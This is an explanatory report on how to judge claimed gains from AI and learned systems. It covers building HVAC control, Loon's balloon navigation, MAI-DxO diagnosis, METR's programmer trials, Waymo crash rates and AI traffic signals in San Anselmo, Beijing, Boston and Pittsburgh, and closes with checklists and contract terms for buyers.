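Luo and colleagues controlled whole plants, but many researchers test a controller in only a few rooms. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings. Only 34 of the papers describe control of a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly allowed for heat that flows in from neighbouring rooms when reporting savings.

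If a controller saves energy by letting one room cool down in winter, heat flows into it through the inside walls, and the heating next door has to work harder. When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the error is

overestimate / true saving = α₁₂ / α₁₀

Here α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and α₁₀ how easily it passes between the room and the outdoors. Suppose a square room has two outside walls and two inside walls, and the outside walls insulate twice as well. Then α₁₂/α₁₀ is 2, and the true saving is a third of the reported one. If the room has no outside walls, none of the reported saving is real.

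Khabbazi and Kircher simulated five very cold days in a building in Indiana, with the better controller running only a quarter of the floor area. The cost of heating that quarter fell from $10.17 to $8.34, or 18 percent. But heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the building saved only 62 cents out of $40.66, or 1.5 percent.

The formula assumes that the controller leaves neighbouring rooms at their usual temperature, and the size of the error depends on the walls, so all 46 papers may not have overstated savings by a lot. The remedy is to meter the whole building, for the same reason that a traffic study should measure delay on side streets and beyond the last signal. Where that is impossible, Khabbazi and Kircher offer a correction based on room temperatures.

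### Balloons over the Pacific

The company Loon flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engine to push them sideways, so they stayed near a target by rising or sinking into a wind blowing the right way. The incumbent was Loon's earlier navigation algorithm, whose procedures engineers had written by hand.

Loon trained its new controller in a simulator, as most researchers do with learned signal controllers. The learned controller then outperformed the old algorithm in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean. According to Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the company later used it across its fleet. A gain in simulation can therefore carry over to the field, even against an algorithm that a company relied on every day.

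Balloons are also easier to test than signals. Several can fly at once in similar winds, and one doesn't affect another the way a queue at one signal affects the next, so an untreated balloon makes a cleaner comparison than an untreated road. The main weakness is that the company compared two of its own products. The 39-day test over one ocean also covered only some of the winds a balloon will meet, although Loon used the controller elsewhere too.

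### Diagnosing published cases

When evaluators compare a learned system with the people who now do the job, they have to decide which people to test and what help to allow them. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a diagnostic system in which one language model plays five members of a medical panel, including one who looks for contrary evidence and one who objects to expensive tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested an early version on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model answers from the case file.

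In that first study, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO was right in 85.5 percent of cases, and 21 general physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were not allowed to use search engines or any other outside source, partly because the answers are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that doctors normally rely on textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 physicians were too few for broad conclusions. The second objection is less serious, because even the best of the 21 got only 41 percent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between MAI-DxO and doctors like these.

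The study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 had a stronger baseline. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that physicians could use textbooks and the internet. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives results with and without such help, and results on more typical cases from American emergency admissions. The last row of the table is a separate study of a different AI model. That study counted answers that were close to correct (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

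| Cases and conditions | AI, percent correct | Physicians, percent correct | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases, no references | 83 | 22 | 61 |
| Very hard published cases, with references | 83 | 36 | 47 |
| Simulated emergency cases | 80 | 47 | 33 |
| Emergency patients' records, different AI | 67 | 55 | 12 |

References alone removed 14 points of the lead. The lead is also smaller on ordinary cases, probably because the journal picks cases that are hard for doctors. The last row can't be compared directly with the others, and it is less certain because that study had 76 emergency cases, so the AI's lead amounts to about nine patients.

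The physicians in the *Science* study were still generalists working alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they were not specialists working together, which is how a hospital would normally handle such cases. The 83 to 36 result is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist with reference books on hard written cases, but how it compares with a hospital team is unknown.

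### How much the test case can show

Unlike controllers tested on a street, a doctor and an AI tested on a written case can both start from exactly the same patient, with no carry-over. But the replay is exact only while they ask for things that are in the file. When either orders a test that the real doctors never did, the model answering the questions generates a made-up but plausible result. This part of the exercise is a simulation, and as with any simulation, its errors could favour one side. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the answers. The reviewers flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

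The language model o3 marked the diagnoses, and the versions of MAI-DxO in the main results also ran on o3. A model could be lenient towards answers that resemble its own, but a check by physicians was reassuring. They marked a sample of 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with o3 on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

A language model may have read the published case, including the answer, during training, a problem with no close equivalent in traffic signal control. The researchers therefore held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems did at least as well on those as on the older ones, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the 2025 result. This safeguard is temporary, because a model trained a year later may have read all 56 cases, and the evaluator would then need new ones.

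The 304 cases include no healthy patients, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ordinary patients have a serious illness, and doctors find 35 of them but wrongly suspect illness in 50 healthy people. Suppose an AI finds 45 but wrongly suspects illness in 150. On a test made up only of sick patients, the AI would score 90 percent and the doctors 70. In a clinic, the AI would find ten more sick patients than the doctors and send 100 more healthy ones for tests. Nobody knows whether MAI-DxO behaves like this. Microsoft's next study, on sorting patients by urgency in the emergency department of a Boston hospital, could provide some evidence.

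Nori and colleagues also ran o3 without the panel, which is like testing a learned controller against a simple rule. Plain o3 was right in 78.6 percent of cases, at an estimated $7,850 per case for tests and visits. With the panel and no budget limit, it was right in 81.9 percent, at $4,735 per case. Almost all of the lead over physicians came from the general-purpose model, and the panel helped mainly by ordering cheaper tests.

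### Programmers who felt faster

The research organisation METR (2026) reports that in a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer over tasks when they could use AI tools. They were working on open-source software, mostly code they knew well. Existing practice here was the same programmers working without AI, so the comparison did not depend on finding different people of equal skill.

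The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but it had actually increased it by 19 percent. A survey like the one that traffic agencies answered about adaptive signals would therefore have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

The trial was small, with 16 programmers according to Fortune. Dubach, a blogger, gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for the slowdown, which barely excludes zero. The result applies to the tools of early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the researchers as saying that the trial's design is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown, although they couldn't entirely rule that out.

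METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. The trial produced data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* says METR was unable to repeat its study. Dubach reports that returning participants finished 18 percent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

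METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Others joined but withheld some tasks, and Dubach puts their share at 30 to 50 percent. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 20 percent. If she withholds two of the four because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the measured saving falls to 12.5 percent, and if she withholds all four, it falls to zero.

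Site selection usually inflates the gain in traffic studies, but in METR's data, selection probably removed the tasks and people that AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates understate the speed-up. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because the selection happened before it. METR could have asked programmers to list all their upcoming tasks first and counted how many they withdrew, but it would still have had no completion times for the withdrawn tasks.

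The outcome has also become harder to measure. A programmer can now set an AI agent to work on one task and start on another. If she finishes two tasks in an hour this way, each took 60 minutes by the clock, but together they took only 60 minutes of her day. Measuring finished work per day would avoid this problem, but the evaluator would then have to randomise days instead of tasks, and there would be far fewer days than tasks.

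### Robotaxis and human drivers

Because nobody randomly assigns trips to robotaxis and human drivers, studies compare the crash rate of Waymo's driverless taxis with a benchmark, which is an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance on similar roads. The comparison's weakest point is that the roads and the crash records may not be alike.

Waymo (2023) reported 85 percent fewer injury crashes and 57 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark over its first seven million miles without a driver. The difference may mean that Waymo's cars are especially good at avoiding serious crashes, or that minor human crashes are missing from the records more often than serious ones.

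The 85 percent reduction also rests on very few crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues report 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for humans. Over 7.14 million miles, that is about 3 crashes for Waymo, where the human rate would produce about 20. Even if the benchmark were exactly right, a count that small is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 56 to 97 percent.

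Chance matters much less now, because Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, about 38 times the earlier figure. But more miles don't correct a bad benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which studied 56.7 million of those miles, built its benchmarks from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes, and either can introduce errors.

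Crash rates vary by type of road, so a fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers has to account for where each drives. If human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 5 on city streets, and drive equally far on both, they average 3. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets and has 3 crashes per million miles would then look no safer than a human, although it crashes 40 percent less often than humans do on those streets. Waymo's published comparisons use benchmarks for surface streets to avoid this problem.

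Unreported crashes can also make a gain look smaller than it is. If human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles but report only 3, and a robotaxi company has 2 and reports both, the records show a reduction of 33 percent when the true reduction is 60 percent. Evaluators can correct for unreported crashes, and EVwire notes that Waymo does so for its injury benchmark. But the correction is an estimate. In this example, an evaluator who assumed that half of human crashes went unreported would overestimate the reduction at 67 percent.

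The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, provides valuable independent evidence. TechSpot reports that the institute found Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81 percent, close to Waymo's own early figure. The overall reduction in crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's lower figure, but the streets there may also be harder for the cars.

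In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. The company was still testing there and had driven few miles, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Austin should still count in the total, as should a corridor where adaptive signals failed, because buyers and regulators most need forecasts for new cities.

Robotaxis' safety advantage over the average driver has held up well in an outside evaluation, in several cities and across a range of crash types. But that average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver in a new car would need a different baseline, and the robotaxi's advantage over that driver is probably smaller.

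### When both sides keep changing

Programming tasks and medical cases are in some ways much easier to study than roads. An evaluator can randomise hundreds of separate tasks in a few months, whereas a city may have only a handful of corridors. A second doctor or a newer AI can also review a case file years later, but an evaluator can't repeat a day's traffic to test a different controller.

A result for a learned system can go out of date before anyone publishes it. SCATS and SCOOT changed slowly enough for a ten-year-old evaluation to be of some use. MAI-DxO's panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, but by only 3.3 points for o3, one of the strongest models in the study. If this pattern continues, the panel will improve accuracy less as models get better. A report on such a system needs to name the exact version and the dates of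 the test. If the supplier updates the system every month, the evaluator can either freeze one version for the trial or test the product with its updates, as Luo and colleagues in effect did.

Existing practice also changes. The doctors who scored 36 percent had textbooks and the internet, but some doctors now ask a chatbot about difficult patients. A hospital with many such doctors should compare MAI-DxO with a doctor who has a chatbot. The lead could then be much smaller, or it could stay large if doctors ignore good advice. Testing doctors and chatbots separately doesn't show how well they would do together.

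When a learned system controls machines, the operator can keep comparing it with the old rules after buying it. A building could run the old rules on one randomly chosen day in twenty, or about 18 days a year. It would give up 5 percent of the saving and get a new estimate of the saving every year, but somebody would have to keep the old rules tuned. The same arrangement would suit traffic signals. It is harder with people who won't go back to working without AI. An evaluator can still randomise them between two AI tools, or between the old and new versions of one tool, to find out which is better, but the trial wouldn't show how much faster either is than working without AI.

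## Grading a claim, with four claims for AI signals as examples

An operator that already owns a learned system can keep testing it against the old rules, but a buyer has to judge it from other people's published accounts, which usually have gaps. Statisticians and regulators have devised schemes for weighing the strengths and faults of such evidence to reach a verdict.

### Existing grading schemes

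The US Crash Modification Factors Clearinghouse, the federal database that supplied several of the crash figures above, gives each estimate up to five stars based on the quality of the study, not the size of the effect. For many years, reviewers marked each study as excellent (2 points), fair (1) or poor (0) on its design, sample size, standard error, potential bias and range of locations. Design and sample size counted double, so the maximum was 14 points. A study needed all 14 for five stars, 11 to 13 for four, and 7 to 10 for three. The clearinghouse has since adopted a more detailed points system.

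A simple before-after study scored no points for design. But if it covered many sites in several states and had a small standard error, it could earn 4 points for sample size, 2 for precision and 2 for locations. Even with no points for bias, its total would be 8, or three stars. A large sample can thus make up for a biased design in the total, although adding sites doesn't remove the bias. Readers should look at the points for each category as well as the stars.

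The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale looks mainly at the design. Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland devised it for a 1997 review of crime prevention for the US Congress. It has five levels:

1. The study finds a correlation at a single point in time.
2. The study measures the outcome before and after the programme, or uses a comparison group without showing that it is similar.
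3. The study compares similar places or groups with and without the programme.
4. The study compares many places or groups and controls for other differences between them.
5. The researchers assign the programme at random.

Sherman and colleagues counted a programme as working only if at least two studies at level 3 or above found a significant benefit and most of the other evidence agreed. A before-after study of one junction is at level 2, and a test that switches a system off and on once is effectively at level 2 too. A randomised switchback belongs at level 5, although the scale's designers had neighbourhoods in mind rather than days. The scale does not account for the choice of baseline or measure. A randomised switchback would still reach level 5 if it compared a new controller with broken signals and timed only cars on the main road.

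A policy the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in the 1980s requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before they publish it. An advertiser that says "tests show" must have such tests. In other cases, the evidence required depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable.

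In 2012 the FTC also settled with five companies that had advertised large energy savings from new windows, some with "up to" figures. The settlements required evidence that all or almost all customers were likely to get the maximum saving. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools and other venues, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

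Under this rule, a signal vendor with sound measurements from one junction could probably advertise the result at that junction, but not promise every city the same gain. The rule doesn't apply to a newspaper report or to a foreign company that sells nothing in the United States. It also doesn't require advertisers to publish their evidence, so a vendor that gives only a percentage on its website may have a good study that a buyer can ask to see.

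### Seven questions to ask

None of these schemes covers everything that matters for a signal, so a buyer needs a list that also includes the baseline and the measure.

| Question | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What changed, where and by how much? | Original values in seconds for named sites and hours | Only a percentage, an "up to" figure or a simulated result |
| 2. What ran the signals before? | Recently retuned plans with the same detectors | Outdated plans, broken detectors or a plan no engineer would choose |
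| 3. What estimates the counterfactual? | A randomised switchback, or similar untreated roads on the same dates | One earlier period with no traffic counts |
| 4. Who chose the sites and hours, and when? | The city fixed them before the test | Somebody picked the best results afterwards, or picked the worst sites from the "before" data |
| 5. Whose delay counts? | Everyone on every approach, and traffic beyond the last signal | Only cars on the main road |
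| 6. Who did the measuring? | An outside analyst with separate data, who gives a margin of error | The vendor, using its own detectors |
| 7. How long did the gain last? | The system still helps after a year or more of ordinary maintenance | All the data come from the first weeks |

The questions are in this order because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. If a 30 percent gain comes from a simulator, there is no need to ask how long it lasted on the street.

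An unanswered question should lower confidence in a claim much less than a bad answer does, because news reports leave out the details of good studies too. Suppose reports omit the baseline for 80 percent of sound results and 90 percent of unsound ones. If a reader initially thinks a result is equally likely to be sound or unsound, a missing baseline should raise their estimate of the chance that it is unsound from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

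### San Anselmo

The U.S. Department of Transportation credits San Anselmo's AI controller at the Hub, the busiest junction in Marin County, with cutting time in traffic by about 30 percent and saving drivers a combined 91 hours. The department's entry doesn't give the original delays or the measurement dates. Its source is a television news story, *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection* (Ramos, 2025), rather than a study.

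Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?*, a reprinted local newspaper report, adds that waits fell by over 30 percent at peak hours and that the vendor, Roundabout Technologies, did the initial analysis. The federal entry includes neither point. The town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect and said the town was redoing the study to make the comparison "apples to apples". In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, his boss, Sean Condry, said the peak reduction was, "I think, about 25%".

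The reported 30 percent cut in waiting probably doesn't apply to the whole day. Condry's saving of 90 hours a day, spread over 65,000 vehicles, is 5 seconds each. If that were 30 percent of the average wait, drivers would previously have waited only 17 seconds, yet Condry says the delay was usually a few minutes. The numbers fit better if most of the saving came at the peak. For example, if the whole saving went to 10,000 peak vehicles, each would have saved about 32 seconds, which is 30 percent of a 108-second wait.

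None of these accounts says when an engineer last retimed the Hub. New cameras made up $25,000 of the $30,000 installation cost. They detect approaching cars from further away than typical detection cameras, so a conventional actuated signal with the same cameras might have achieved part of the gain.

Conventional retiming has produced a similar figure in the same town. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Sir Francis Drake Boulevard and Red Hill Avenue Signal Timing Project* describes new timing plans for 16 signals, 12 of them San Anselmo's, in a 2013/14 programme. Signal delay fell by 29 percent, and the work cost $79,875, or about $5,000 per signal. This too was a simple before-after comparison, done as part of the project. The commission expected the total time saved over five years to be less than three times the first year's saving, so it evidently thought the benefit would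 fade.

The 29 percent applies to a whole road and may not be achievable at the Hub. Condry told Governing that the town had never managed to synchronise the Hub, because coordinating it in one direction causes problems in another. Still, a 30 percent reduction alone doesn't show that AI did better than an engineer would have.

The evidence supports saying that, by early estimates from the vendor and the town, peak waits at one junction were 25 to 30 percent shorter after a new controller and new cameras were installed. This evidence is at level 2 on the Maryland scale. The repeat study could raise confidence considerably if it compares similar dates, reports traffic volumes and includes every approach.

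### Beijing

The two Beijing claims leave more questions unanswered. For the system in Haidian, Beijing Daily reports that speeds rose about 21 percent and a congestion index fell about 19 percent. It gives no original speeds, dates or traffic volumes, and no comparison with roads without the system. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) identifies the company behind the system as ZKBRAIN.

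The 13 junctions with published results are all in one area, Sidaokou, so it is less likely that someone picked the best individual junctions, although the area itself may be favourable. The two percentages may also describe the same change. A 21 percent rise in speed shortens a trip by about 17 percent, so an index based on travel time would fall by roughly that much without any further improvement.

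The baseline is also doubtful. Beijing Daily compares the system with lights that keep one timing all day, but the city's traffic police already had an "intelligent" signal-control project covering 1,700 locations, which Beijing Lirui Accounting Firm evaluated in *1700处智能交通综合信号控制系统项目绩效评价报告* (2024). If the Haidian junctions were part of that project, their old timings were probably better than the article suggests. In Tongzhou, another district, AI replaced isolated fixed-time signals with a coordinated network, according to *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a case study from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Ordinary time-of-day plans can also coordinate signals, so part of any gain there may have been possible without AI.

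In Chaoyang, the 15 percent reduction in delay applies to "main" junctions, and Beijing Daily doesn't say how many of the 62 those are. The headline claim that stops on Chaoyang Road fell by half refers to an off-peak round trip past 58 signals, on which stops fell from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8. A separate figure, a 25.2 percent fall in stops, is for main roads after the system introduced green waves.

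The system went into use in June, and the article appeared on 26 August. If the "before" data came from the school term, the summer holidays could explain some of the improvement. One of the system's five AI agents handles evaluation, but the article doesn't say whether that agent, the company or the police produced the published results.

In a third Beijing system, the navigation company Amap recommends signal timings to the police. Beijing Daily's *车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026) reports that average stopped time fell by 19.4 percent at nearly 100 junctions after the recommendations began. At one junction, stopped time fell by 23.3 percent when the existing green time was simply divided differently. At another, it fell by 28.9 percent after northbound or southbound traffic from one approach got a separate green. An engineer could have made either change. The AI may still be valuable if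 it finds such changes sooner than engineers would, or at more junctions than they can check, but that would not show that it controls the lights better.

More detail is available for Shanghai, where Yang (2026) reports that average speed at 360 junctions rose from 21.87 to 24.53 kilometres an hour, according to third-party navigation data. Those speeds imply a rise of 12.2 percent, slightly less than the 12.9 percent given in the article. This small difference may come from averaging the junctions differently, but a reader could not have noticed it without both speeds.

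The later Shanghai figure, a 4.1 percent rise at more than 1,200 junctions, is much lower than the earlier one. If it includes the first 360 junctions and they kept their gain, the other 840 or so gained less than 1 percent on average. This calculation is rough, because the two figures may cover different hours or weight the junctions differently, but it is still a reason not to expect the results from Beijing's first junctions to hold across the city.

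The published evidence for Beijing supports the claims that traffic moved about 21 percent faster at 13 junctions in one part of Haidian after the AI system went live, and that average delay was over 15 percent lower at an unstated number of junctions in Chaoyang. Both improvements may be real and due to the AI, but a reader can't tell how much of either would have happened without it.

### Green Light

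Google's Green Light uses trips recorded by Google Maps to model each junction and suggests timing changes, which city engineers can accept or ignore. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Google's preliminary data suggest that Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30 percent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 percent.

The figures came from 70 junctions, most of them without adaptive control. Google's product manager said the company had selected test junctions to avoid complications such as bus and bike lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. Shortening one group's wait is most likely to lengthen another's at junctions with these features. Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit, and engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored Google's suggestions because they had timed the lights to favour buses or keep traffic out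 of residential areas.

Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan who is developing a similar tool, told Scientific American that such results depend on the baseline. His tool cut time spent at junctions by up to 20 percent and stops by up to 30 percent in Birmingham, Michigan, but he puts little weight on those figures because the town's fixed timings were out of date.

The emissions cut is also smaller than it sounds. Congestion accounts for only about 2 percent of US transport emissions, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate that Scientific American cites. Removing a tenth of that would cut transport emissions by about 0.2 percent, before counting any extra driving that faster roads encourage.

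Boston's evaluation is better evidence. The city worked with INRIX, a traffic data company separate from Google. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that at junctions newly retimed in the second phase, delay fell by 13.5 percent and stops by 20 percent on average. These averages are more useful to another city than the "up to 33%" reduction in stops given in the announcement's opening paragraph.

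The announcement doesn't give the dates, the number of junctions in the second phase, or any results for untreated roads or pedestrians. The programme looks for congestion hotspots, so regression to the mean may have added to the gain.

Boston could easily find out how much Green Light adds to ordinary engineering, because it also carried out 81 traditional retimings in the same fiscal year. If delay fell by about 13 percent at those junctions too, Green Light's advantage would be in cheaply finding junctions that need attention. For a fairer test, the city could list the junctions due for retiming and randomly assign half of them to Green Light.

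The Boston result supports the claim that vehicle delay averaged 13.5 percent less after the city retimed signals with Green Light's help in the second phase. It doesn't support the claim that any city can expect 30 percent fewer stops.

### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Surtrac has been running on real streets longer than the other three systems. Stephen Smith, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led its development. Surtrac's AI doesn't have to learn, because the controller at each junction plans a schedule for the vehicles it detects. The controller also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect.

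Surtrac's first pilot, in 2012, covered nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood. The developers timed drives before and after installation, and reported that trips took about 25 percent less time and involved about 40 percent less waiting. They compared the system with the existing signal timings rather than freshly retuned ones. A simple before-after study by a system's own developers is also at level 2.

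The two percentages are plausible together. Smith told a White House conference that urban drivers spend 40 percent of their time idling, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pittsburgh’s AI Traffic Signals Will Make Driving Less Boring*. Cutting that idling by 40 percent would shorten a trip by 16 percent. The remaining 9 points could come from less braking and accelerating, or drivers in East Liberty may have spent more than 40 percent of their time idling.

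Later results for Surtrac add little. The travel time reductions of 24 to 26 percent that Radin and colleagues collected probably come from two results. The estimate that Surtrac halved crashes comes from six junctions, which are too few to support a safety claim.

The pilot is good enough evidence that test drives through nine junctions took about a quarter less time after Surtrac took over. Pittsburgh later extended the system to about 50 junctions, which suggests the city was satisfied. A test on that larger network, alternating between Surtrac and plans an engineer had just retuned, would show whether Surtrac still helps after years of ordinary use.

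### Matching the evidence to the decision

None of these four claims comes with published evidence of a gain over well-tuned conventional signals. A city may still be right to act on one of them if the purchase is cheap and easy to reverse.

Weak evidence was enough to justify San Anselmo's trial at the Hub, provided the town could return to its old timings. If drivers together save the claimed 90 hours each weekday, they save 22,500 hours over 250 weekdays a year. That is worth about $440,000 at the roughly $19.50 an hour that the Metropolitan Transportation Commission used for the earlier retiming. The system costs $12,000 a year to run, plus $6,000 a year if the town spreads the installation cost over five years. The benefit would cover these costs even if the true saving were only about 4 percent of the claimed one.

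A city can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a wrong purchase. If a test would reliably show whether the system works, the city should test before buying when

(1 − q) L > q G + K

Here q is the probability that the system works, L is the money the city can't recover if it doesn't, G is the benefit a working system would have delivered during the wait, and K is the cost of the test.

For the Hub, L is about $42,000, which covers installation and a year's running costs. Six months of the claimed saving is worth about $220,000. With q at 0.5, the expected cost of a wrong purchase is $21,000, but the expected cost of waiting is $110,000 plus the cost of the test. Buying immediately is better unless a working system would deliver less than about a fifth of the claimed saving.

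Suppose a city is considering a $50 million contract for 500 junctions. Six months of benefits are worth $10 million, and a test costs $1 million. With q at 0.5, buying without a test has an expected cost of $25 million, compared with $6 million for testing first. The city should test first unless it is already more than about 82 percent sure that the system works.

A city can usually install the system at a few junctions, test it there and decide on the rest later. San Anselmo had a $250,000 grant to put the system at all 12 of its lights and had already begun the expansion while it was redoing the Hub study. At $10,000 to $15,000 for each further junction, plus about $4,000 a year, a mistake wouldn't be ruinous. But the town could have run a switchback at the Hub, with 16 weekdays per arm, in less than seven weeks and used the result to decide whether to continue.

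Safety claims need much more evidence. San Anselmo's assistant public works director told Governing that the technology increases safety, but a junction with ten crashes a year would take 64 years to produce the about 640 crashes needed to detect a 10 percent reduction. The evidence would have to come from many sites, and a city shouldn't accept shorter delays as evidence of safety.

The stakes are also high when new signals could replace a construction project. *The heavily congested Calif. highway now controlled by AI* (2026) reports that California has switched on AI signals along nine miles of Highway 68, near Monterey, in a pilot that could make roundabouts there unnecessary. The relevant comparison is therefore with roundabouts as well as with the old signals. Roundabouts can also prevent crashes, as mini-roundabouts did in the British study described earlier, so travel times alone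 aren't enough to choose between the options.

Well before the Highway 68 signals went live, Stump (2024) wrote to the county transportation agency's board to ask how the state would objectively document existing traffic as a baseline for measuring the system's effect. This is the right time to ask, because nobody can collect "before" data once the new system is running.

### Terms for the contract

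A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing, and most of the information missing from these four claims is easy to require at that stage.

- **An advance test plan.** The city and vendor agree in writing on the sites, dates, baseline, primary measure and largest acceptable loss for side streets and pedestrians. If either side later wants a change, the final report lists it with the reason.
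- **Off-on rights.** The city can switch the system off on any schedule it chooses, without a penalty or the vendor's permission. The old plans stay loaded in the controllers, and somebody has the job of keeping them up to date. This also gives the city something to fall back on if the cameras or network fail.
- **Raw data.** The city receives every detector reading, signal change, fault and software version, in a format it can use without the vendor's software. It may keep the data after the contract ends, share them with researchers and publish poor results as well as good ones.
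- **Independent analysis.** The city hires an analyst for a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result. The analyst uses some data that the vendor doesn't collect, such as travel times from Bluetooth readers, and publishes a margin of error.
- **A staged purchase.** The first contract covers only the test sites and gives the city an option on the rest at a fixed price. If the city declines the option, it owes nothing for the other junctions.

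The city may also want to pay according to results, but a single pass mark makes the payment depend partly on luck. With 16 days per arm and travel times that vary by 5 percent from day to day, the standard error of the measured gain is about 1.8 percentage points. If the city pays only for a measured gain of at least 3 percent, a useless system would pass about 5 percent of the time, and a system with a true gain of 5 percent would fail about 13 percent of the time. If the fee instead rises gradually with the measured gain, a small chance error changes the payment only slightly.
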